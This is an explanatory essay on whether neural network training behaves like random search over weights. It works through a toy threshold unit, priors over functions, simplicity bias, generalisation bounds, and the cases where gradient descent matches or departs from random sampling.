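# Is neural network training like random search? The first approximation, the secondary effects and how strong they are

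## What does it mean to say that training resembles random search?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, passes it through layers of simple units and returns an output, such as a label. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. These factors and constants are the network's weights, or parameters. The designer chooses the layout of the units and their connections, called the architecture, before training.

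Training is the search for weights that give the right outputs on a set of examples with known answers. The training loss is a single number that measures the network's errors on those examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes the small change to all the weights at once that would lower the loss most steeply, makes that change and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using all of them. Most networks in use are trained with SGD or a close variant such as Adam.

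Modern networks are usually overparameterised, which means they have many more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Such a network can fit the data in countless ways, most of which are useless on new data. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the labels of a standard set of small photographs and found that SGD still reached zero training error with only moderately more computation, which showed that these networks can memorise meaningless labels. With the correct labels, the same training yields networks that also do well on new photographs.

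*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on 10,000 images to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and nearly two million weights. It is tested on 100 further images, which can be labelled in 2^100 ways (about 1.3 × 10^30), all compatible with a perfect score on the training set. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, as coin-flipping would. About 10^-23 per cent get three or fewer wrong. The networks that SGD produced got about two wrong on average.

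Something must be steering training towards that tiny minority. It may be gradient descent itself, which much of the research focused on for a long time. It could also be the architecture, if most weights that fit the data give good solutions regardless of how the weights are found. Comparing training with random search is a way to distinguish these explanations.

### A network small enough to count

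Here, random search means drawing all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, and redrawing them all until the network gets every training example right. The distribution is normally the one used to initialize SGD, or something close to it. Picking weights at random in this way is different from picking uniformly among the functions that fit the training examples. The difference is easiest to see in a case where every possibility can be listed.

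Take a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. Let each of the three parameters be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 conceivable functions, where a function is what the network computes: its outputs for all the inputs under consideration.

Suppose first that $b = -1$. The sum can exceed zero only if both inputs are 1 and both weights are 1. So one of the nine weight settings computes AND, and the other eight output 0 for every input.

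With $b = 0$, the unit outputs 0 on (0,0). In four settings, neither weight is 1, so the unit outputs 0 on every other input too. The remaining five settings give five different functions: OR, "$x_1$", "$x_2$", "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", and "$x_2$ and not $x_1$".

With $b = 1$, the output on (0,0) is 1. The four settings with no negative weight output 1 on every input. The other five again each give a different function: "not $x_1$", "not $x_2$", NOR, "$x_1$ implies $x_2$" and "$x_2$ implies $x_1$".

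So "always 0" has 12 of the 27 settings, "always 1" has 4, and eleven other functions have one apiece. XOR, XNOR and NAND have none. (No single unit of this kind can compute XOR or XNOR with any weights. NAND is missing only because the allowed values stop at 1; it would need something like $b = 2$ with both weights at −1. The gap between 12 and 4 comes from ties, since a sum of exactly zero counts as 0.)

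The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions are computed by far more settings than others. The arithmetic of this unit gives "always 0" a disproportionate share of the settings, even though nobody designed it to.

Suppose the unit must now output 0 on two training inputs, (0,0) and (1,0). Its outputs on the other two inputs are unconstrained, so four functions fit: "always 0", AND, "$x_2$", and "$x_2$ and not $x_1$". Twelve settings produce "always 0", and one setting produces each of the others. Random search draws settings until it hits one of these 15, each equally likely, so it returns "always 0" with probability 12/15, or 80%. Choosing uniformly among the four functions would give "always 0" only 25% of the time.

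Whether that preference helps depends on the correct rule. Random search gets the two unseen inputs wrong 13% of the time on average if the correct rule is "always 0", but 87% of the time if it is "$x_2$". A uniform choice among functions is wrong 50% of the time in either case. The volume hypothesis is the further claim that the preference of real networks suits real data. Under this hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict new data well fill far more of weight space than those that do not.

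### Prior, posterior and optimiser probability

For a real network the weights vary continuously, and counting settings becomes measuring volume, weighted by the distribution that supplies the draws. Write $\theta$ for a full setting of the weights, $M$ for the parameter-function map and $P_{par}$ for that distribution. The prior over functions is

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[M(\theta)=f]\,P_{par}(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

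where the bracket counts 1 if the weights compute $f$ and 0 if they do not. In words, $P(f)$ is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute $f$ before anyone has looked at any data. In the toy case it is 12/27 for "always 0" and 1/27 for AND.

The posterior, $P_B(f\mid S)$, is the chance that random search returns $f$ when the training set is $S$. For a function that fits $S$,

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} ,$$

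where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For a function that does not fit, the posterior is zero. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood that is either 1 or 0, and it is why the literature describes random search as Bayesian. The B in $P_B$ stands for that.

The data rule out some functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain. "Always 0" was 12 times as likely as AND before training and still is afterwards. Any bias in random search towards one fitting function over another was therefore already present in the untrained network. Mingard and colleagues add that, according to earlier work, the exact shape of the weight distribution makes little difference to $P(f)$, at least for reasonable choices and for networks built from ReLU units (which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise).

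SGD needs a quantity of its own. The optimiser probability, $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$, is the chance that SGD, started from random weights and trained on $S$, ends at $f$:

$$P_{SGD}(f\mid S) = \iint \mathbf{1}[M(\theta_{f})=f]\;P_{SGD}(\theta_{f}\mid \theta_{i},S)\;\tilde P_{par}(\theta_{i})\;d\theta_{i}\,d\theta_{f}$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the starting weights, $\tilde P_{par}$ is the distribution they come from and $\theta_f$ are the weights at which training stops. Mingard and colleagues normally stop after the first pass through the data that leaves the network with no training errors, and they discard runs that never reach that point. A network with no training errors is called an interpolating network. To estimate the probability, one trains thousands of networks from fresh random weights and counts how often each function appears.

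The two probabilities measure different things. $P_B$ depends on how many weight settings *compute* a function. $P_{SGD}$ depends on how many starting points *lead* to it, its basin of attraction. There is no general reason for these to agree, and the random-search account is the claim that for neural networks they roughly do:

$$P_{SGD}(f\mid S) \approx P_B(f\mid S)$$

We can check the toy unit by hand. For an example whose right answer is 0, let the loss be the sum $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Training takes one example at a time, with steps of size 1. Each wrong answer lowers $b$ by 1, and if the example was (1,0) it lowers $w_1$ by 1 as well. $w_2$ never moves, because $x_2$ is 0 in both training examples. Suppose training starts at $w_1=w_2=b=1$, where the unit computes "always 1". The example (0,0) gives a sum of 1, so $b$ drops to 0. Then (1,0) gives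 a sum of 1, so $w_1$ drops to 0 and $b$ to −1. Both examples are now right, and the unit computes "always 0".

The last two columns below show the results of doing this from all 27 starting points, once with (0,0) first in each round and once with (1,0) first.

| Function at the end | Uniform choice of function | Random search | SGD, (0,0) first | SGD, (1,0) first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 25% | 80% (12/15) | 81% (22/27) | 78% (21/27) |
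| AND | 25% | 7% (1/15) | 4% (1/27) | 4% (1/27) |
| $x_2$ | 25% | 7% (1/15) | 7% (2/27) | 7% (2/27) |
| $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 25% | 7% (1/15) | 7% (2/27) | 11% (3/27) |

This example shows what the claim looks like when it holds, though one unit with three parameters is not evidence about real networks. Replacing a uniform choice with random search raises "always 0" from 25% to 80%. Using SGD instead of random search changes that figure by only one or two percentage points, up or down depending on a detail as small as the order of the examples.

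SGD ends at AND, however, little more than half as often as random search does, because the only run that finishes there is the one that started there. So the two procedures can reach a common outcome about equally often and still differ a good deal, in proportion, in how often they reach a rare one.

The agreement is also about functions rather than weights. Random search finds each of the 15 fitting settings equally often. In the run with (0,0) first, SGD finds some of them three times as often as others, but most of that unevenness cancels out when we add up the frequencies of the settings that compute the same function.

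Joar Skalse, one of the paper's four authors, presented the research to AI alignment researchers in a forum post, Skalse (2020), *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. A later review beneath the post condenses the idea into what the reviewer calls a "kind-of-silly" model, in which the final weights are a sample from the initialisation distribution, conditional on the weights being optimal. This is a helpful way to remember the idea, but taken literally it is a stronger claim than the one Mingard and colleagues tested, because they compared the probabilities of functions, not of weights. They also counted two networks as the same function whenever they agreed on every training image and on the small test set, usually 100 images, even if they differed on other images.

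### Which solution, and how fast

The claim that training resembles random search is about which solution training finds, not how long it takes to find it. The claim can therefore hold even though random search would take far too long to train a neural network.

On average, random search needs $1/P(S)$ draws. For the toy unit that is 27/15, fewer than two. But if every further yes-or-no example rules out half of the remaining weight settings, 30 examples take about a billion draws, and 10,000 examples take a number of draws with more than 3,000 digits. Real networks may need fewer, since random draws produce some labellings more often than others, but researchers who have actually run this procedure, under the name Guess and Check, find it impractical beyond a few dozen examples. Mingard and colleagues ran SGD to zero error on 10,000 images a million times, but they had to estimate the posterior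 for random search by mathematical approximation.

So gradient descent does something that random search cannot do at realistic network sizes. The steps of SGD are not random in the relevant sense either. Chance enters through the starting weights and the choice of batches, but every step follows the slope of the loss. According to this account, SGD run from many starting points still reaches different functions in about the same proportions as random search would, if random search could run for long enough. An optimiser could easily have reliably found a small region of the fitting weights that random draws almost never hit, and then we could learn nothing about trained networks by counting weight settings.

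### "First order" and "second order"

The terms "first-order" and "second-order" come from the same two sources. In the abstract of their paper, submitted in June 2020, Mingard and colleagues call the posterior "the first order determinant" of where SGD ends up. They add that "second order differences" remain and are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure such as batch size and learning rate. In the discussion under Skalse's post, a commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, called random search a pretty good first-order approximation. He said that second-order effects clearly exist too, but that he was still quite unsure how strong or important they are. An earlier comment in the thread had given a reason for doubt, which was that training might look less like random search the more gradient descent one does.

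"Second-order" here means secondary, as when a physicist gets most of an answer from a simple model and then works out the corrections. It does not refer to second derivatives. In machine learning the term usually does, since a second-order optimiser takes the curvature of the loss into account, while plain SGD, a first-order method, uses only the slope. The analogy with physics is a little loose, because a physicist's expansion usually has a small quantity that guarantees that later terms are smaller than earlier ones. Nobody has written down such an expansion here, so the size of the secondary effects has to be measured case by case.

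If the account is right, only part of a network's inductive bias is a secondary effect, though people often treat all of it as one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure arrive at one fitting function rather than another, and random search has plenty of it. In the toy case, the whole difference between 25% and 80% is architectural bias, since no optimiser is involved. The secondary part is the optimiser bias, which appears only when gradient descent finds the weights and moves the 80% to 81% or 78%. In papers on the "implicit bias of SGD", the term usually refers to the optimiser bias alone, so a paper can show that this bias exists and still leave open whether it accounts for much of why networks predict well.

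## Why would randomly chosen weights that fit the data also predict well?

A network's architectural bias helps it predict only if the functions favoured by that bias resemble the ones behind real data. Defenders of the random-search account argue that random weights favour simple functions, and that the rules behind real data tend to be simple too. Researchers can test the claim about random weights without training anything, but the claim about real data is harder to test.

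### Random weights mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the prior over functions directly in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passed them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and returned a single 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 input patterns and therefore 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

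If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank $r$ closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

a pattern that statisticians call Zipf's law. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds all the way down to the last rank, the most probable function is about 10^39 times as probable as the least. That range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot measure a probability much below one in ten billion.

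To find out what the frequent functions had in common, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, its outputs on the 128 patterns in a fixed order. They scored each string with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens text by replacing repeated sequences. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a typical string of coin flips scores high. All the frequent functions had low scores, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

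The same paper contains a rougher check on a larger network, a four-layer convolutional network (a design for images that applies the same small filters at every position). The researchers drew random weights, recorded how each network labelled 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and estimated the probability of each labelling. The more probable labellings were again less complex, measured here by how densely the boundaries between labels run among the images.

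### Why a probable function has a short description

An argument from information theory makes this result less surprising. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the function's table of outputs.

Start with a program that contains the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights. Given unlimited time, it could go through every weight setting (at whatever finite precision the weights have), work out $P(f)$ for every function, and list the functions from most to least probable. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most $2^k$ functions can have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more. Any function that probable must be among the first $2^k$ on the list, which means that about $k$ bits are enough to give its position. The program and the position together describe the function completely. If the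 program takes $c$ bits, then, apart from some small bookkeeping terms,

$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

For example, a function that comes up once in a thousand draws takes about 10 bits plus $c$ to describe. The constant $c$ is the same for every function, and it is small because a few lines of code can describe even a large architecture.

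No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. In practice, researchers replace it with an estimate $\tilde K$, such as the Lempel-Ziv score, and let two constants absorb the mismatch:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this form of the bound from earlier work on other input-output maps, where it had worked for cases as different as RNA folding and a model for pricing options. The bound requires the map to be simple compared with its outputs. It also requires many inputs to lead to the same output, since otherwise the outputs' probabilities could not differ.

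The bound requires probable functions to be simple, but it allows simple functions to be improbable or even impossible. NAND is about as simple as AND, for example, yet none of the unit's 27 settings computes it. A network that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would also satisfy the bound, because writing out any function's table takes only 128 bits. So, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the argument does not prove that any network is biased. It only restricts the form that a bias can take, and the evidence that networks have one comes from sampling them.

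### Complex functions are far more numerous

Even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, the outcome may still probably be complex, because there can be far more complex functions. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with strings of zeros and ones. Few strings consist almost entirely of one digit, but exponentially many are balanced, with about half of each. A random procedure could make each balanced string very improbable and still usually return one of them.

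The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. If the probability instead falls a little more slowly, as $2^{-\alpha K}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, the total probability at each level grows as $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the functions at a level 100 bits higher are collectively about a thousand times as likely, so a modest weakening of the bias toward simple functions could ruin prediction.

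*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this by weakening the bias. The experiment used tanh units, which squash their sum into the range from −1 to 1. When the standard deviation of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, is large, a deep tanh network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. (In ReLU networks the size of the weights makes little difference, because larger weights mostly rescale the output.) The network again had seven binary inputs, this time with ten layers of 40 units, and $\sigma_w$ ranged from 1 to 8.

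At $\sigma_w = 1$, the total probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity, as expected from the cancellation. At $\sigma_w = 8$, it was concentrated on complex functions. The researchers estimate that each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were enough complex functions to outweigh this bias.

For each target function, they then trained both versions from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 patterns, using a variant of SGD, until the networks made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the chaotic network predicted much worse than the $\sigma_w = 1$ network. Its most common solution was typically more complex than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 1$ network's was typically simpler. Both did poorly on very complex targets. For comparison, choosing uniformly among the 2^64 functions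 that fit the training data gave predictions no better than chance.

In another test, with 100 training patterns, the researchers discarded all solutions above a chosen limit on complexity. As they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the uniform choice made more errors. The error rate of the $\sigma_w = 1$ network hardly changed, because it rarely produced the more complex solutions that the higher limit allowed.

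The pattern was similar on images. With 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a larger $\sigma_w$ or more layers led to more errors on new images. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased network.

There is a possible confound here, because $\sigma_w$ also sets the point from which SGD starts. The damage could come from the optimiser having a worse start and have little to do with the prior. To check, Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the results of training from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs gets through $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 64$, that is about one chance in 850. So the probability that random search ends at complexity $K$ should be roughly proportional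 to

$$P(K)\,(1-\epsilon_K)^m ,$$

where $\epsilon_K$ is the typical error of the few best functions at that level. The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the data. The product matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of $\sigma_w$, three targets and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that the prior did most of the damage. It is coarse evidence, though, since two procedures can find solutions of similar complexity without finding the same solutions.

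Why layered networks should have such a prior is still an open question. In the abstract of a London Institute talk, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), the physicist Thomas Fink announces a proof that in one exactly solvable layered model, the probability of an output gets closer to decaying exponentially with its complexity as depth increases. Extra layers weakened the bias in the chaotic tanh networks, so this result cannot hold for every architecture. The rate of decay also matters as much as its exponential form, as the example with $\alpha = 0.9$ illustrates.

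### What counts as simple for a network?

One weakness of scoring a function as a string of bits is that it treats the inputs as items on a list and ignores the distances between them. In numerical order, for example, 0111111 and 1000000 are neighbours, although they differ in all seven digits. This matters because predicting well on a new photograph depends largely on treating it like similar photographs.

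A function that a short program can compute may still be very sensitive to changes in its input. For example, a very short program computes the parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd, but changing any single input changes the output. Valle Pérez and colleagues partly addressed this problem by trying other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. A function's probability under random weights correlated with all of them. Some functions counted as regular by one measure but not by another, and the researchers left open which measure best captures the regularity of real data.

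Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, used measures that do take distance into account. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, computed the output at each point on a grid and treated the result as a greyscale picture. They then used Fourier analysis to break the picture into waves, where gradual changes in brightness give low frequencies and fine detail gives high ones. They also measured how well low-order polynomials describe the picture and how well it compresses, and the three measures largely agreed.

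With ReLU units, almost every random network computed a low-frequency function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as the weights or the number of layers increased. The width of the layers had no effect. The researchers also designed a network whose random weights produce all frequencies equally. Its outputs look like white noise, and they found it practically useless for prediction, although gradient descent can train it. Therefore, only some neural network designs have a simplicity bias.

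If ReLU networks are biased towards smooth functions, they should fail on rules that are easy to state but not smooth. Teney and colleagues tested this with lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depended on whether dividing the list's sum by $M$ left a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. They used $M$ = 10, 7 and 4. A smaller $M$ makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. The ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly for all three values, but it predicted well only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other kinds of unit predicted well for all three, once the researchers tuned a multiplier that biases the network towards more complex functions. The best multiplier was larger for rules that alternated faster.

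A program for $M = 4$ is no longer than one for $M = 10$, but the smoothness of the rule changed. For these networks, simplicity therefore seems closer to smoothness than to program length. The results also depended on more than the match between rule and network, because some kinds of unit failed however carefully the researchers tuned the multiplier.

This experiment used gradient descent, so its result could again be due to the starting point. To test this, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end at complex solutions, so the architecture seems to matter more than the function the network computes at the start.

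The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, raises a similar difficulty. It has one of the shortest programs, but a plain network with many layers can compute it only if the weights carry every input value intact through each layer, which random weights almost never do. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make it easy, because the input passes straight through if the layers themselves contribute nothing. Teney and colleagues found that residual connections gave random networks some of the lowest levels of complexity, whatever kind of unit the networks used.

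The coding bound allows simple functions to be improbable, so the identity function is consistent with it. But the identity function is evidence against the looser claim that networks are biased toward any function with a short description. Whether a function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and the architecture determines that language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of these arguments, also treats the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

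Similar effects appear in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Teney and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 with random weights to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The sequences were fairly repetitive by the Lempel-Ziv measure. Switching to ReLU units made them simpler, and switching to tanh or sine units made them more complex.

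### How much data random search needs

An argument that doesn't refer to simplicity turns simplicity bias into a guarantee about prediction. Let $p$ be the probability that a single random draw of the weights computes the target function, which gives the correct answer for every input. Random search stops when it draws the target, if not sooner, because the target fits any correctly labeled training set. It therefore makes at most $1/p$ draws on average.

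The draws do not depend on the data, so one could write them all down in advance, then look at the training set and pick the first that fits. In effect, random search chooses from a list of about $1/p$ hypotheses, however many functions the network could express.

Now take any hypothesis on the list whose error rate on new data is at least $\epsilon$. It fits $N$ random training examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon N}$. With about $1/p$ hypotheses on the list, the chance that any bad one fits is at most about $e^{-\epsilon N}/p$. This becomes small once

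$$N > \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\epsilon}.$$

For example, let $p = 2^{-100}$ and suppose we want an error rate below 10%. Since $\ln 2^{100}$ is about 69, we need about 700 examples, plus some more depending on how confident we want to be. This calculation does not use the number of weights.

The list is not quite fixed in practice, because its length depends on when the search stops. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, dealt with this and proved that random search reaches an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

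$$N > \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

for $p$ below 1/2 and $\delta$ below 1/5. At 95% confidence, the extra term adds about 110 examples to the 700.

They also derived a version about volume. With high probability over the choice of training set, the bad solutions (those with error $\epsilon$ or more) make up less than a fraction

$$\delta = 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon N - \ln(1/p)}{6}\right)$$

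of all the weight settings that fit. In the example with $p = 2^{-100}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, 2,000 training examples bring this fraction below one in a billion. So the volume hypothesis is a theorem wherever $p$ is large enough compared with the amount of data.

Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, since nobody can write down the target function. A related bound in the paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues avoids the problem by using $P(S)$, the probability that random weights fit the training set. For $m$ examples, the average error of random search satisfies

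$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If each of $m$ examples halves the remaining volume of weights, then $P(S) = 2^{-m}$ and the bound allows an error of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If 1,000 examples together leave a fraction of $2^{-100}$, the bound guarantees an error below about 8% (at 95% confidence). The bound is therefore low only if random weights that fit the earlier examples usually get the next one right too. Bounds computed from approximate values of $P(S)$ for several architectures followed the actual errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 fairly well. Applying these bounds to trained networks also assumes that SGD samples the fitting weights nearly uniformly.

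### Large networks that contain a small one

The coding bound gives an upper bound on the probability of a function, but a guarantee needs a lower bound on $p$. Buzaglo and colleagues found one by counting the ways a large network, which they call the student, can imitate a small one, the teacher.

The theorem assumes that there are only two labels and that a teacher network, with as many layers as the student but narrower ones, labels every input correctly. It also assumes that each weight can take one of $Q$ values, including zero, and that random search draws each value with equal probability. Finally, it assumes that units output zero when their summed input is zero, as ReLU and tanh units do.

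Consider a network with one hidden layer, $d_0$ inputs, $d$ hidden units in the student and $d^\star$ in the teacher, without additive constants. The student computes the teacher's function if $d^\star$ of its hidden units copy the teacher's weights exactly and all the other hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, because nothing they compute reaches the output. This fixes $d_0d^\star + d$ weights, and each takes its required value with probability $1/Q$. Hence

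$$p \ge Q^{-(d_0 d^\star + d)} .$$

Suppose there are 20 inputs, the teacher has 3 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight takes one of four values. The student has 21,000 weights, and a guarantee that counts all of them equally would need about 290,000 examples for a 10% error. But the student can imitate the teacher with only 1,060 of its weights fixed, which lowers the number to about 14,700. Someone who knew the teacher's size and searched only networks of that size would need fewer than 900. Most of the 14,700 examples are needed because the outgoing weights of the 997 idle units have to be zero.

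For deeper networks, the full theorem replaces $\ln(1/p)$ with

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(d_l^\star d_{l-1} + d_l^\star\right)\ln Q ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d_l$ and $d_l^\star$ are the widths of layer $l$ in the student and the teacher. The amount of data therefore still grows with the student's width, because each teacher unit has to ignore all the idle units in the layer below. If every unit has its own multiplier, as in some common designs, a single zero switches off an idle unit for all later layers. The main term then depends only on the teacher's size, plus a cost proportional to the student's width. Even so, the guarantee becomes worthless if the student is wide enough, and for some very wide networks random search provably can fail.

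Buzaglo and colleagues proved similar results for convolutional networks and for two-layer networks with continuous weights. With continuous weights, drawing an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero, so they instead assumed that the data lie at least a minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For standard Gaussian data, they found that this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, which made the continuous result no better than the one for weights with $Q$ values.

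Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what size the narrow teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The teacher would need one-eighth as many channels per layer (channels play the role of width in a convolutional network) and about 241,000 parameters for the bound to match the roughly 30% error of ResNet18, a standard image network. It would need about 159,000 parameters for the bound to match ResNet50's 25% error. These are not trivial networks, but they would have to label every image correctly, and the researchers note that no network of any size has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. They extend the result to imperfect teachers, but this version needs much more data for small error rates. The theorem shows convincingly how uniform weights can produce a strong bias, but it does not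 establish that this mechanism is why ImageNet networks work.

### The same argument without neural networks

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues that a simplicity bias is nearly unavoidable, because building an object at random differs from picking one at random. In his main example, he builds a random logical formula from a random branching tree. He labels each branching point AND or OR by a coin flip and puts a randomly chosen variable or its negation at the end of each branch. He repeats this with new trees until one fits the training data.

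Suppose there are $n$ variables and the smallest tree that computes the target has $L$ gates. Earlier results on random trees imply that a large random tree computes the target with probability at least $\tfrac14(8n)^{-L}$. This is a lower bound on $p$, so Berchenko can use the same argument as before. Random search needs at most about $(8n)^L$ attempts, and a bad formula, one that is right on at most a fraction $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ of inputs, fits $s$ examples with probability at most $(\tfrac12+\epsilon)^s$. The search therefore avoids bad formulas with high probability as $n$ grows, if $L$ is below a constant times $s/\log n$.

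He gives the example of black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels and a million training examples, and estimates that the formula can have on the order of 350,000 gates. That figure leaves out the constant. If we require 90% accuracy and use the inequality in the proof, the limit is closer to 12,000 gates. This is still a large formula, far more complicated than anything a uniform choice among functions could learn from a million examples.

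This example doesn't use gradient descent, so it shows that randomly constructed predictors can predict well without a special optimiser. It doesn't establish whether trained neural networks predict well for the same reason. Berchenko also gives an example in which the bias towards simple functions is too strong. In a ReLU network with random weights and no additive constants, each layer has some chance of outputting only zeros, and once one layer does, every later layer does too. With enough layers, the network almost certainly outputs zero for every input, which is as simple as a function can be but useless for most purposes.

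### Is volume an explanation?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that good solutions occupy a large volume because of simplicity bias, so their volume is not a separate explanation. They write that volume as a basic explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined", since whether a solution predicts well depends on data outside the training set. Researchers can, by contrast, measure simplicity bias before they choose a task, because it is a property of the network and its weight distribution.

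For a particular task, the claim that good solutions fill most of the volume of weights that fit the data is factual and could be false, so calling it a tautology is too strong. The charge is fair when someone uses volume to explain why networks predict well, because "most fitting weights predict well" restates what needed explaining. Simplicity bias explains more, because it gives a reason to expect large volumes for some targets and small ones for others.

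This explanation depends on an assumption about the problem, that real targets are simple in the network's own sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes the same point about the bounds, which are tight only if the prior allows a short description of the models that fit the data. We can't use the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, because that success is what we are trying to explain.

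Teney and colleagues suggest that networks' preference for simple functions suits real data partly because of how people selected today's architectures. Researchers have tried many designs over the years and kept the ones that worked on the data they cared about. ReLU units, layer normalisation and residual connections all favour simple functions.

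## How closely does gradient descent match the random-search prediction?

Simplicity bias is a property of randomly drawn weights, so it explains trained networks' behavior only if gradient descent finds each function with roughly the same probability as random search. The two procedures agree exactly in one simple kind of model.

### A linear model where the match is exact

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its only training example is the input $(1,1)$, with correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, so every solution has the form $(1+t,\;1-t)$ for some number $t$. Random search and gradient descent's initialization both draw each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

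Gradient descent lowers the squared error $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. The slope is the same for both weights, so each step changes them equally and their difference stays constant. If training starts at $(a,b)$, it ends at $t=(a-b)/2$. The variance of $a-b$ is 2, so the variance of $t$ is $2/4 = 1/2$.

Random search keeps only the draws whose weights add up to very nearly 2, since an exact hit has probability zero. When two independent weights follow the same bell curve, their sum is independent of their difference, so $(w_1-w_2)/2$ still has a variance of 1/2 among the draws it keeps. Both procedures produce a bell-shaped spread of solutions in which $t$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

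According to Mingard and colleagues, a 2017 workshop paper by Matthews and colleagues proved this for linear regression in general, under the name "sample-then-optimize". *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the method to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille and gives a version for noisy data. This version draws starting weights and random noise, then minimises a squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. With no noise, it picks the solution closest to the starting point, which is also where plain gradient descent ends in a linear model.

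The match depends on where training starts. Suppose gradient descent starts from weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, while random search still draws them with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent then gives $t$ a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.71. The output on the new input (1,−1) is $2t$, so the trained models give nearly the same output, while the random-search models' outputs vary widely. Random search would match again if it also drew the smaller weights, but that would change its prior.

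The match also depends on the shape of the distribution the weights are drawn from. If both procedures draw weights uniformly between −2 and 2, the standard deviation of $t$ is 0.82 for gradient descent and 0.58 for random search. In the discussion under his forum post, Skalse conceded that in the more extreme case where all weights start at zero, a network will not behave like random search at all.

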